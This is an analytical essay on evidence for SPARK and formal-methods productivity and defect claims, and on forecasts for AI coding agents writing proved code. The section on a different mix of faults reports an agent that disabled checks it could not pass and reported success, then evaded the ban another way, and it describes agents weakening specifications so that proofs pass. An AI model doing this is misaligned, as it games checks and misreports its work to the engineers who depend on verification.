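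| C-130J: 80% off testing | Lockheed | Expected budget | Experienced Lockheed engineers | None published | Requirement tables and templates |
| C-130J: a tenth of Ada's errors | Analysts for the Ministry of Defence | Other suppliers' programs | One SPARK supplier | Independent static analysis | Different suppliers and tasks |
| SHOLIS: 0.22 defects per thousand lines | Praxis | None | About eight Praxis engineers | Warranty, little known use | Light use |
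| MULTOS: 0.04 defects per thousand lines | Praxis | None | Praxis engineers | Warranty, one copy in use | Light use, 70% of code not SPARK |
| CDIS: 0.75 defects per thousand lines | Praxis | None | Praxis engineers | Years of use, two academics | Careful specification, no SPARK |
| iFACTS: at most 25 lines a day | Altran | None | Altran engineers | Daily use, no defect list | Effort figure may be incomplete |
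| MISRA C: one major bug per 30 violations | A Toyota employee | None | Infotainment programmers | Unknown | Count depends on the rules checked |
| VDC: up to 60% off repairs | Survey respondents | Other respondents' projects | Unknown | None | Small groups, different products |
| NVIDIA: two programs converted in three months | NVIDIA staff | C, for speed and size only | Small in-house team | None published | Isolated, hand-picked programs |
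| 2009 survey: 92% report better quality | Project staff | Their own impressions | Half had considerable experience | Varied | Satisfied users answered |
| Thales: beginners proved real code | Thales, AdaCore and Altran | None | Ada engineers new to proof | None published | Help from the tool's makers |
| Two contractors: reliability of 0.77 against 0.56 | University of Maryland | The other contractor | One team per method | 7,000 tests | Chance difference between teams |
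| Elevator trial: formal teams more correct | Sobel and Clarkson | Students without the method | Volunteers | None | Self-selection |
| NSA interns: no defects found | The NSA | None | Three students | Unknown | Existing patterns to copy |

Several of these explanations come down to which projects people reported, what they compared them with, or who did the work. The plausible size of each effect can be compared with the claimed gains.

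### What happens if only the best projects appear

Suppose many companies write software in an ordinary language, and their projects' defect densities vary lognormally, meaning the logarithms follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, σ, is 1, about two-thirds of the projects lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median. A project at the 90th percentile has 13 times the defect density of one at the 10th.

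If only the best quarter publish their results, the middle one of the published projects is better than 87.5% of all projects. On a bell curve, that point lies 1.15 standard deviations below the middle:

**published median ÷ true median = e^(−1.15 × σ) = e^(−1.15) ≈ 0.32**

If the true median were 5 defects per thousand lines, the published median would be 1.6. Readers might credit the language for this apparent threefold improvement, although it had no effect.

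The apparent gain over the true median, shown in the last three columns, depends on how widely projects vary and how few of them publish.

| Spread | Worst tenth's boundary ÷ best tenth's | Best half publish | Best quarter publish | Best tenth publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| σ = 1 | 13 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| σ = 1.5 | 47 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 12 |
| σ = 2 | 170 | 3.9 | 10 | 27 |

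The earlier cases suggest a σ of 1 to 1.5 for defects. The worst C program in German's table had 40 times as many anomalies as the best. A range that wide is typical of a σ of about 1 if the analysts looked at 20 C programs, and about 1.6 if they looked at only five. The four Praxis projects with at least one reported defect give a σ of about 1.4, though part of that spread comes from small counts and from differences in how heavily customers used the systems. Selection could therefore plausibly produce a three- to sixfold gain, but a tenfold gain would need very strict selection or an unusually wide spread.

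Real selection is rarely so strict, because companies also publish mediocre results and withhold some good ones. Suppose companies publish results from 30% of the better half of projects and 10% of the worse half. Three-quarters of the published projects come from the better half, and with σ = 1 the apparent gain is only 1.5.

Industry figures are usually averages, which has the opposite effect, because a few terrible projects pull an average well above the median. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, the average is 1.65 times the median, so comparing the best quarter's median with the industry average would show a 5.2-fold gain instead of a 3.2-fold one.

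Selection can bias published figures only when someone sees the result before deciding whether to report it. This could have happened with Praxis's table of five projects, customer stories on a vendor's website and most conference talks. It is hardly a concern for the Ministry of Defence's analysis, because the ministry commissioned the work on many suppliers' code before anyone knew how SPARK would do. Tokeneer is also less exposed to this bias than it looks. Widmaier of the NSA had already co-written a paper about two contractors whose programs both missed their target, so people in the agency were willing to publish embarrassing results.

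Praxis gave outsiders one opportunity to check for selection. In the 2005 talk that reported the five defect densities, Chapman also named two newer projects, for monitoring the health of jet engines and of aircraft, without any results. Figures for those two would be useful, good or poor, because Praxis named the projects before reporting how they turned out.

### Industry norms without a source

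A claimed gain is a ratio, so an error in the baseline matters as much as an error in the result. Sutton's workshop compared the C-130J code with "industry norms" without saying whose. When someone on a mailing list asked in 2020 what "correctness" means in Correctness by Construction, Thomas answered that it means over 90% fewer defects than the reader is probably achieving now, which makes the baseline each reader's own defect rate. Thomas may have been partly joking, but this is a tenfold claim of the same kind as the others.

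Published norms exist, but they are easy to misuse. *Algorithm-driven Development*, the paper on the 22,444-line company program, cites a survey of 109 projects with an average of 7.47 defects per thousand lines. The effect of using 7.47 as the norm for defects found after delivery is dramatic:

| Project | Defects per thousand lines after delivery | Apparent gain over 7.47 |
|---|---|---|
| CDIS | 0.75 | 10 |
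| SHOLIS | 0.22 | 34 |
| The company program | 0.089 | 84 |
| MULTOS | 0.04 | 187 |

The company program has a defect density below the 0.1 that Hall claims for Correctness by Construction, although the paper reports no use of SPARK or proof. Its developers drew flowcharts and derived tests from them. Few users or lenient counting may explain the low figure, but the same may be true of the Praxis projects. Almost any carefully tested program will look outstanding when compared with an average that mixes defects found in testing with defects found in use.

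Praxis's claims were much more modest when it compared itself with other disciplined developers. According to Chapman's talk, the company's productivity and defect rate were "as good or better than" those reported for the Team Software Process, for Cleanroom and for companies at the top level of the Capability Maturity Model. The claim is believable, and since none of these approaches requires SPARK, it implies that much of the tenfold gain over ordinary industry comes from discipline.

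Industry norms for project success are no more reliable than those for defects. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) observes that few surveys of project success publish their definitions, methods or raw data. Of the two surveys it quotes, the Standish Group's put the success rate at 28%, and a British survey of 1,027 projects put it at 12.7%. Nearly all the British successes were maintenance or data conversion projects, and only three of more than 500 development projects succeeded. A method with a 50% success rate would therefore be almost twice as successful as the industry by the Standish figure, and more than 80 times as successful by the British figure for development projects.

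Size and domain can distort a ratio just as much. Praxis's own productivity varied more than fivefold between projects, so comparing a simple project in the new language with a difficult one in the old could show a fivefold gain without any improvement in method. The reverse comparison could hide a real gain.

The C-130J's 80% has another kind of baseline, a budget that Lockheed never spent. If testing without SPARK would really have cost a fraction *f* of that budget, the true saving is:

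**true saving = 1 − 0.2 ÷ f**

If the budget was accurate, the saving was 80%. If the planners had budgeted twice what they needed, the saving was 60%, and it disappears only if they had budgeted five times what they needed. An inflated budget alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

### Late fixes at 30 times the cost

Much of the commercial case for SPARK assumes that mistakes become far more expensive the longer they remain. *Principles*, a page on Hall's website, begins its argument for Correctness by Construction with the claim that the cost of removing errors "increases dramatically through the lifecycle". One common version is that a defect costs 30 times more to fix after release, and its citations can be followed backwards:

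1. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*, work for the defence company BAE Systems. They write that a flaw costs 30 times more to fix after production than in the design phase, and cite a blog post.
2. The post is by Mateer, in *The Cost Savings of Fixing Security Flaws in Development*. Mateer works for HackerOne, which sells security testing and code review, and gives "roughly 30 times" for security vulnerabilities found in production rather than during development. The source is a US government report.
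3. That report is NIST's *The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002). A table there gives relative costs of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 30 for errors found at successive stages. Its title includes the words "Example Only".

The number 30 was an illustration that became a claim about vulnerabilities in the blog post and then about software flaws in general. Mateer also gives an example in which a fix takes 30 minutes during review and 15 hours in production, again a ratio of 30, but both times are assumptions.

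NIST collected some evidence from four developers of design software, who estimated that a coding error took 2 hours to fix if they found it during coding and 10 hours if they found it after release, a ratio of five. The same report quotes a 1995 study in which the ratio for errors in requirements reached at least 470, so an author could cite the report for very different ratios.

The estimated value of early detection depends heavily on the ratio used. NIST's illustrative costs and spread of errors give an average of 12.4 units per error. If developers caught every error in the stage where it arose, the average would be 1 unit, a saving of 92%. With the four developers' estimates, the average falls from 3.9 hours to 2.4, a saving of 38%. Even perfect early detection would therefore save those developers less than half of what Lockheed reported for its tests.

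A popular version of this claim, that a bug costs 100 times more to fix late, is credited to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to *Computer Things*, a newsletter by the software writer Hillel Wayne, no such study exists. *Rubric*, a set of notes on these claims, traces the related ratios of 1, 6.5, 15 and 60–100 to course notes from 1981.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced the claim that issues take more effort to resolve in later phases. Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related work. Boehm's data came from large systems of the 1970s, and he also reported a smaller rise for small projects. In 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, Menzies and colleagues found no consistent or substantial rise in effort.

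The test is limited because all 171 projects followed the Team Software Process, whose careful reviews may have left only easier problems for later phases. Menzies and colleagues also defined a large effect strictly, requiring the effort in a phase to exceed the total effort in all earlier phases. If effort rose by half in each phase, from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25, the third phase would take more than twice the effort of the first without meeting that definition. But two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes the Team Software Process, which also promises to catch defects early, so the result went against their interest.

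This weakens any estimate of SPARK's savings that multiplies the number of defects caught early by 30 or 100. It weakens the C-130J claim less, because ordinary commercial projects do not have to repeat MC/DC tests after a late change.

### How exceptional the team would have to be

Team skill is the rival explanation that promoters find hardest to exclude, because expert companies choose demanding methods. Direct evidence on how much programmers differ is of limited use. In an exchange about defect data, Martyn Thomas (2021) pointed to Watts Humphrey's analysis of more than 8,000 programs by 810 industrial developers. Derek Jones replied that its defect densities covered only detected defects, with no record of how hard anyone had looked for them.

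Chapman reported a small experiment in which one engineer took Humphrey's Personal Software Process course and used SPARK for its eight programming exercises. The slides plot the engineer's results against the averages for people who took the course. Everyone did the same exercises, which makes this a better comparison than one between an aircraft computer and a badge reader. But the engineer was a volunteer with an interest in SPARK, and the slides do not show how the same person did without it.

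The spread between whole projects gives a rough substitute. Praxis's five productivity figures have a σ of about 0.7, and its defect densities about 1.4. These values mix skill with task, size and luck, so they probably overstate how much skill alone varies. If skill accounted for all of the spread, the team would have to stand this far above the median:

**standard deviations above the median = ln(gain) ÷ σ**

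| Spread between teams | Twofold gain | Fourfold gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1 team in 12 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 500,000 |
| σ = 0.7 (Praxis's productivity) | 1 in 6 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 2,000 |
| σ = 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 94 |
| σ = 1.4 (Praxis's defect densities) | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 20 |

A good team could easily explain a twofold gain. Praxis recruited people who could write formal specifications, and it could easily have ranked in the best sixth of software companies whatever language it used. A fourfold gain in productivity would need the best team of about 40. Skill alone almost certainly couldn't produce a tenfold gain in productivity, but it could produce a tenfold reduction in defect density, because defect counts vary much more.

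A better process could produce a similar gain without rare talent. The defects that remain after delivery are:

**remaining defects = defects made × (1 − share removed)**

Raising defect removal from 90% to 99% cuts the number of remaining defects tenfold. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2018) reports that the software measurement specialists Jones and Bonsignour credit a combination of formal inspection, static analysis and formal testing with removing up to 99% of defects. "Formal" here means following a strict procedure and does not imply mathematics. Praxis removed 330 of the 336 known faults in SHOLIS (98%) before delivery, leaving six. At 90% removal, about 34 would have remained.

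These effects also multiply. If selection, skill and an easier baseline each improved the results by a factor of 2.15, together they would produce a tenfold gain (2.15³ ≈ 10). None of those factors would look suspicious alone. The language might still have helped, but a tenfold gain is possible even if it did not.

Some evidence suggests that skill is not the whole explanation. Neither the NSA's interns nor the Thales engineers who learned to prove code were experts, yet both groups managed the work. This weakens the idea that only a rare team can use SPARK, though neither trial measured a gain. The best control for skill is the comparison within Tokeneer, where the same engineers made their worst errors outside the SPARK core, though the core took more effort per line.

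Large studies of ordinary programming languages also suggest caution about tenfold effects. Menzies and colleagues cite research on 728 projects that found only a modest benefit from strong typing, which is a much milder restriction than SPARK's. The researchers warned that other factors might explain even that benefit.

### Three replies from the defenders

Defenders can fairly object that these rival explanations differ in every case, yet Lockheed, the Ministry of Defence's analysts, the NSA, NVIDIA and Thales all reported something favourable. If the method had no effect and five independent parties each had an even chance of a favourable result, all five would get one only once in 32 times.

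That argument assumes that the results are independent and that all of them are reported. If people publish every favourable result but only one in five unfavourable ones, a published result is favourable 83% of the time even if the method does nothing, and five in a row are favourable 40% of the time. The parties also overlap. Croxford of Praxis co-wrote the account of Lockheed's project, and staff from AdaCore and Altran co-wrote the Thales paper. The ministry's analysis is the hardest to dismiss on these grounds. Its figures support a clear advantage of about six times over average Ada, but almost none over the best Ada program.

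The argument from mechanism is stronger. Where engineers have run the proofs in full, whole classes of error cannot occur, whoever wrote the code and whichever projects got published. How much this is worth depends on the share *p* of defects that belong to the excluded classes:

**largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − p)**

Excluding whole classes of defects gives a tenfold reduction only if those classes make up 90% of all defects. The NVIDIA manager's figure of 70% of common vulnerabilities would give a reduction of at most 3.3 times, and only in vulnerabilities. On SHOLIS, unit testing and code proof together found about 71 of the 330 faults, so proof would have reduced the total by a factor of only 1.27 even if it had caught all of those 71 or so. SHOLIS was already written in Ada, whose compiler rejects many mistakes that C accepts, so a C project would have more to gain. Proving the absence of run-time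 errors almost certainly brings a real benefit, but these figures suggest that it reduces all defects by less than tenfold unless the baseline is very poor C.

Defenders also argue that a supplier promises a fixed price or a warranty before the result is known, which leaves less room for selection on results. The strength of this argument depends on how much work a repair takes. Developers in NIST's study estimated an average of 13.1 hours for a bug found after release. At that rate, Praxis would have needed about 10 person-days to repair the six SHOLIS defects, or 0.25% of the project's effort. Sixty defects would have taken 2.5%, which a company could absorb fairly easily. If recertification made each repair take ten times as much work, sixty defects would take a quarter of the project's effort, and the promise would carry a serious financial risk. A warranty therefore shows that the supplier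 did not expect a disaster, but it can't distinguish a defect density of 0.2 from one of 2 unless repairs are expensive.

### How reviewers grade the evidence

Reviewers of formal methods as a whole, including some who favour the methods, are less impressed by the evidence than promoters are. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock all work on formal methods, and Foster and Woodcock have both taken part in checking Tokeneer. All three write that strong evidence for the methods' effectiveness in practice is "still scarce". They describe most of the existing evidence as anecdotal, seldom drawn from comparisons, often produced in research laboratories, or too old to reflect current tools. They place a large part of it at level 6 or 7 on a scale of evidence quality taken from other researchers, which they consider too weak to support conclusions.

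They are more critical of methods that a team applies from the start, as Praxis did, than of tools that check finished code, and they judge that there are too few practical case studies of such methods for firm conclusions. They also cite Jones and Bonsignour, who found very little data on several questions that need answers before proofs of correctness can become useful professional tools. *Computer Things* says there is almost no empirical evidence that formal methods make software cheaper to deliver, because the field is so small that hardly anyone has studied it.

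Ladkin disagrees and is astonished that anyone with software expertise still denies that these methods work. Ladkin cites Praxis's project histories, the long service record of software in civil aircraft, and IEC 61508, an international safety standard that highly recommends formal methods for the most demanding systems.

The standard records the opinion of a committee of experts, so it doesn't measure the benefit. The aircraft record is evidence that careful engineers can produce extremely reliable software. The National Research Council agrees that software has played a part in only a handful of aviation incidents, and reports that many people credit the certification process and the culture around it for this. But engineers have certified aircraft software in several languages, with and without proof, so the record cannot show what SPARK added.

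Much of the disagreement therefore arises because Ladkin and the reviewers ask different questions. Ladkin asks whether teams that use these methods deliver reliable systems, and the answer is fairly clearly yes. The reviewers ask how much worse the same teams would have done without the methods, which needs a comparison that hardly anyone has made. Ladkin has strong evidence on the first question but almost none on the second, and the tenfold and fourfold figures are all claims about the second.

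Failures in service could help settle the question if investigators recorded what kind of software failed and how its developers built it. Gleirscher and colleagues looked at 377 public incident reports from aviation, road vehicles, rail, energy and other industries. The reports seldom traced an incident to a software fault or a mistaken specification in enough detail to tell which methods the developers had used.

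## Forecasts about AI-generated code

An AI coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs tools on it, reads the results and tries again. Agents now produce code much faster than people can review it, so several specialists propose having them write in languages whose programs a tool can check. Forecasters hardly use the SPARK figures, though these look like natural inputs for predicting what this would cost and how many defects would remain.

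### Who makes the forecasts

In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make formal verification mainstream. He reasons that models are getting good at writing proofs, and that wrong proofs do no harm because a proof checker rejects them. The forecast relies on one cost figure and no defect figures. Engineers needed about 20 person-years to verify the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C, or about half a person-day per line. Kleppmann concludes that for most systems bugs have cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and he expects AI to change this.

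Put as a rule, proof pays for itself if:

**defects prevented per thousand lines × cost of each defect > cost of proof per thousand lines**

At half a person-day per line, proving a thousand lines of code takes 500 person-days. If proof prevents five defects in those lines, it saves effort only if each defect would have taken more than 100 person-days to deal with. Repairs after release took an average of 1.6 person-days in NIST's study, so proof would have to take about one-sixtieth of the effort to be justified by avoided repairs alone. A smaller reduction would be enough where failures are expensive, and Kleppmann points out that users bear much of the cost of bugs. The number of defects prevented matters as much as the effort of proof, but nobody has measured it for SPARK against a proper baseline.

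AdaCore sells tools that such a policy would require, and has argued for them several times in 2026. Its July announcement, which carried the 60% savings figure from VDC's survey, also said that users of memory-safe languages trust AI-generated code more than users of C and C++ do. That claim concerns users' opinions, not defect counts. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Quentin Ochem, AdaCore's chief product officer, argues that the choice of language matters for AI-written code. Ochem's evidence is a seven-year-old SPARK proof that no longer passed with the newest prover. An agent repaired it in about an hour, while Ochem had expected to need several days. The code was already correct, so the agent spent that hour maintaining a proof, not writing new software.

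The most specific cost forecast, AdaCore's *Migrating C to Ada SPARK with Agentic AI* (2026), estimates that an agent should need 10 to 30 minutes and a few cents to convert a C file of 200 to 500 lines and prove it free of run-time errors. It also estimates that converting the core of the data-transfer program curl, about 150,000 lines, should take weeks of computing. That many lines would fill 300 to 750 such files, which would take 2 to 16 days at the stated rate, so the two estimates roughly agree. But AdaCore had finished only nine units, mostly self-contained calculations, and expects code that relies heavily on memory manipulation or function pointers to need human help, so the cost of converting easy files may be a poor guide to the cost of converting hard ones.

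In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) proposes combining AI with formal specification and proof, because a program is useful only if it is correct or nearly so. Meyer also co-wrote the review of deployed verified systems by Huang and colleagues, who avoid calling any program "bug-free" because a proof depends on a specification and a compiler that may be wrong.

ITPro's *‘1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code’* takes its title from the goal that Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, set for moving C and C++ code into Rust. Hunt later described the work as research and denied that Microsoft was rewriting Windows with AI. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a blog post that reprints Hunt's announcement, expresses doubt that the approach will help the old systems that run taxes, payments and social security.

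The sceptics mostly accept that proofs work but dispute what people claim for them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, welcomes AI-written verified software. But Hatfield-Dodds sees gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and the real world. A proof about code closes only the gap between specification and implementation.

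### What carries over to code written by AI

A proof that code has no run-time errors is about the code itself, so it holds whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The same is true of flow analysis. The guarantee still covers only the SPARK code and depends on correct hand-written justifications and a compiler that translates the code correctly.

A defect density measured on human-written code does not carry over to AI-generated code. Tokeneer's 0.5 defects per thousand lines reflects its three engineers, their specification and reviews, and the later searches for defects. If an agent replaces the engineers, the number and kinds of mistakes change, and so do the reviews. Lines-per-day figures do not carry over either, for the same reason, and they also depend on how much of the work the customer had already done.

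Some of MISRA C's benefits also apply to AI-generated code. A tool can confirm that the code obeys the decidable rules, and compliant code is easier to analyse whoever wrote it. But many rules exist because people misread certain constructs, and models may not make those mistakes or may make different ones. The NXP hit rates reflect which constructs NXP's programmers got wrong, so a manager cannot use them to decide which rules matter for a model.

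### A million lines at the old rates

Suppose a customer wants a million lines of new SPARK code and simply applies Praxis's published rates:

| Rates from | Person-days | Person-years | Defects after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeneer (38 lines a day, 0.5 defects per thousand lines) | 26,000 | 130 | 500 |
| MULTOS (28 lines a day, 0.04 defects) | 36,000 | 176 | 40 |
| SHOLIS (7 lines a day, 0.22 defects) | 143,000 | 704 | 220 |

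The forecast range is too wide to plan with. One company did all three projects, yet effort varies more than fivefold between them and defect rates more than twelvefold. Chance widens the range further because the defect counts are small. Tokeneer's five defects are consistent with a rate of 160 to 1,170 per million lines, and MULTOS's four defects are consistent with 10 to 100.

The calculation also assumes that a million-line system, 100 times the size of Tokeneer's core and four times the size of iFACTS, is a collection of small, independent systems. The C-130J mission computer came close to meeting that assumption because it had many independent functions. In most large systems, the parts depend on one another, and people must specify those dependencies too.

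### What the 2026 projects changed

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand. In May 2026 he used a pre-release Claude model to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory mistakes. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that one engineer supervised up to 64 copies of the model, which translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, so Sumner has an interest in the result, but other companies already run the Rust version.

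At that rate, one engineer would translate a million lines in 21 days for about $308,000, which would meet Hunt's goal five months after Hunt announced it. At Tokeneer's rate, a million lines would take 26,000 person-days and cost about $13.7 million at the $65 an hour that VDC assumed. If the AI rate holds, engineers' time no longer determines the cost of producing code.

Bun's 48,700 lines a day is 1,280 times Tokeneer's 38, but AI accounts for only part of the difference. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the translation by hand, which is about 880 lines per person per day. That is 23 times Tokeneer's rate, because translators do not have to work out what the program should do. By that estimate, the remaining factor of about 55 is the gain from AI.

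Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig or Rust. The suite and the old program together served as the specification. Sumner counts 19 regressions, things that worked before the translation and then failed. One came from an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. The assertion looks almost the same in both languages, but Zig evaluates the condition in every build, while Rust drops that kind of assertion from the released version. Evaluating this condition also did work the program needed, so dropping it caused the failure.

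Projects that also prove things about the code cost more human time, and two of them give usable measurements.

For *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp supervised AI agents that wrote about 76,000 lines of Ada and SPARK, including cryptography, secure network connections and a chat client. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, wrote none of the code, contracts or proofs. The tools proved that the SPARK code was free of run-time errors and that a few of the mathematically simpler parts computed the right result.

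Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision and 150 euros of model use. One of them has 3,800 lines, so the three averaged less than 4.2 hours and 40 euros per thousand lines. Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but bases this on a single module, which took a junior SPARK developer about six weeks and an agent about six supervised hours. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative.

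Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, attempted a much stronger proof. They proved properties of the machine code of xv6, an existing teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, including its behaviour after power failures. Agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof in 102 days. If both researchers worked on it every day, they verified about 33 lines of xv6 per person-day, compared with about two for seL4.

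Scaling each project to a million lines gives very different amounts of human time:

| Project | What checked the result | Person-days for a million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Bun translation | Existing tests and the Rust compiler | 21 |
| Philipp's three modules | SPARK proof, mostly of no run-time errors, plus standard tests | Under 530 |
| xv6 proof | Proof about the machine code | Up to 31,000 |

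The last figure is slightly higher than the naive forecast from Tokeneer, even though agents wrote the proofs and the kernel already existed. The figure includes building the proof framework from scratch, so a second kernel should cost less. So in 2026 the cost of a million lines depends mainly on what the customer wants checked.

Kleppmann's rule can also be applied to actual figures from the xv6 project. The proof exposed ten bugs in the kernel, or 1.5 per thousand lines, and took up to 31 person-days per thousand lines. It would save effort only if each bug would otherwise have caused about 20 person-days of work. That threshold is a fifth of the one for seL4 but still about 12 times the average repair time in NIST's study.

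None of these projects gives a defect density that can be fairly compared with Praxis's. Dividing Bun's 19 regressions by its 780,000 lines of Rust gives 0.024 per thousand lines, which is lower than MULTOS's figure. But Sumner counted the regressions within eight weeks of merging the code, and the count leaves out bugs copied from the original code. Philipp describes two defects that passed every proof, which would give 0.03 per thousand lines, but he chose them as examples and found them before anyone relied on the software.

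### The cost of saying what the code should do

Requirements and specification took 57 of Tokeneer's 260 person-days. If AI eliminated all the other work and left that part unchanged, a million lines would still take about 5,800 person-days at Tokeneer's rate. That would be a 4.5-fold reduction in effort, far less than the 55-fold gain on Bun.

In AdaCore's *Challenging Agentic AI with SPARK using OpenUxAS* (2026), product manager Tony Aiello argues that people need to carefully review only the public routines and their contracts, because the tool proves that the hidden code obeys them. This is a real advantage over reading a million lines of C, but contracts are long too. Tokeneer had 0.8 lines of contract for each line of code and SHOLIS had 2.7, so a million lines of code would have 0.8 to 2.7 million lines of contract. If a tenth of those are public and a reviewer can check 500 a day,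 an assumed rate, the review takes 160 to 550 person-days. If all of them need reading, it takes 1,600 to 5,500.

The fast projects of 2026 avoided most of this work because someone had already defined the correct behaviour precisely. Philipp's agents worked from published standards, many of which had official test cases. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a working kernel, but they still had to design the specifications carefully, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

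Many companies have no written requirements to start from. Li and colleagues found that their electronic warfare software at BAE Systems had no documented requirements for individual functions. They also show that a proof can establish very little. They needed seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9, but the contract required only a result greater than zero, so a function that returned 1 instead of 45 would also have satisfied it. An agent can easily write the seven lines, but it cannot recover a requirement that nobody wrote down.

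Companies could also ask a model to write the specification, and the model may get it wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes model-written specifications that omit properties or accept incorrect outputs, and finds that models succeed less often on harder problems. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) warns that a model can copy a fault from the code into the specification, so that the faulty code passes verification.

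In Aiello's experiment, an attempt at proof exposed mistakes that an AI agent's tests had missed. Aiello asked the agent to write requirements and tests for a drone's existing C++ sensor software, and then to rewrite the software in SPARK. The agent copied the mistakes in the C++, including a calculation that could give a sensor a view of negative width. The tests covered 98% of the C++ code, and the SPARK version matched the C++. Aiello found the mistakes when trying to prove that no run-time error could occur, because the faulty calculations had no sensible limits for some inputs.

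That attempt also shows how fast forecasts go out of date. In April 2026 Aiello's agent could prove almost nothing without weeks of help. In July, AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) described an agent that took about four hours to prove that a simulated rover's position-estimating code was free of run-time errors. The agent failed only to prove a stronger property, that repeated estimates stay within fixed limits, and the engineer came to think that SPARK was the wrong tool for proving it.

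### Questions the checker never gets

Both defects in Philipp's account violated published standards. In one, an agent wrote an encoder that always used two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the encryption scheme. In the other, an agent swapped two inputs when computing the keys for a secure connection. The code had no overflows or bad array accesses, so every proof succeeded. Official test cases exposed the faulty encoder, and the first encrypted message to an independent program exposed the swapped inputs.

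A stronger theorem still leaves some properties unproved. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system prints nothing else. A kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem. They ran the system to check that it does respond. They did not prove that one program cannot learn another's secrets, which may be what a buyer of a secure system cares about most.

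Human-written SPARK programs had the same weakness, as Tokeneer's silent fallback to default settings showed. When AI writes the code, people no longer come across such omissions while writing it. On SHOLIS, engineers found about a third of the classified specification faults by thinking hard about what the specification meant. If agents write both the specification and the proof, somebody has to schedule that thinking as a separate task.

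### A different mix of faults

An engineer and an agent can both finish with code that passes every check and still leave different faults, because they may respond differently when a check fails. Suppose each writes 100 routines, of which 30 are wrong. The checks catch 27 of the wrong ones and miss 3. The author then repairs the 27, and some repairs satisfy the check without curing the fault:

**wrong routines left = 3 + 27 × share of repairs that only satisfy the check**

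About 4 wrong routines remain if a careful engineer makes such a repair 5% of the time, and about 17 remain if an agent that tries only to pass the check does so half the time. All the routines pass in both cases, so the pass rate is the same despite the fourfold difference in wrong routines.

The share depends on how hard it is to pass a check without fixing the code. Code that still contains an overflow cannot pass a sound proof unless the agent exempts it from proof or adds a false assumption. Contracts are easier to satisfy without a fix, because an agent that writes them can make them weaker.

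One of Philipp's agents once switched off checks it could not satisfy and reported success. Philipp banned the method, but the agent later achieved much the same effect another way. Human review caught the first case, and Philipp still relies on review because the second method has legitimate uses. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports that weakened specifications also appear in other research where models write the specification, so its method lets a separate audit overrule the proof tool.

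AI-written SPARK may contain fewer overflows than Praxis's code did, but more mistakes in contracts. Tokeneer's overflow was missed because the engineers had left overflow checks out of the proof, whereas an agent can attempt every check overnight. None of Tokeneer's five known defects came from an engineer weakening a contract to make a proof succeed, so its defect density can't be used to estimate how often agents would do so.

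### What the old figures can bound

| Forecast | Use of the old figures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proved code will have no defects | Bound | Specialists using proof and review still left defects in Tokeneer and SHOLIS |
| The most a buyer should pay for a small, familiar program | Bound | Specialists can write it at 7 to 38 lines a day |
| Effort for a million lines | Illustrate | AI has changed the rate, and the old projects were much smaller |
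| Savings on testing | Illustrate | The C-130J shows why early checks save costly test rounds, but AI also changes the price of tests |
| Defect density of AI-written SPARK | None | The old densities describe other authors and reviews |
| Errors in AI-written C compared with AI-written SPARK | None | The tenfold ratios compare different suppliers |
| How often models weaken specifications | None | Nobody recorded anything similar |
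| Effect of MISRA C on AI-written C | None | It lacks a baseline even for human programmers |

The two bounds are loose. Tokeneer's five defects show that its level of proof doesn't guarantee perfect code, but they don't set a minimum for defects, because an agent that proved more could do better. The price bound applies only if specialists are available, and few companies could hire enough of them for a million lines of code.

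AI models could make it much cheaper to run experiments that fill the rows marked "none". A trial with six human teams would take about 500 person-days. A model could write the same small program ten times in C and ten times in SPARK, from one set of requirements, for a few hundred euros at Philipp's prices. Independent testers could then run the same tests on all 20 versions, as the University of Maryland did with the two badge readers. Differences in team skill could not explain the result, because one model would write every version. If every SPARK version did better than every C version, chance alone would produce that outcome about once in 185,000 trials.

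Nobody appears to have published such a trial for SPARK. The testers would have to write their tests without the model's help, or the tests and the code could reflect the same misreading of the requirements. The result would apply only to one model and one kind of program, but a company could repeat the experiment in a few days whenever it changed models.
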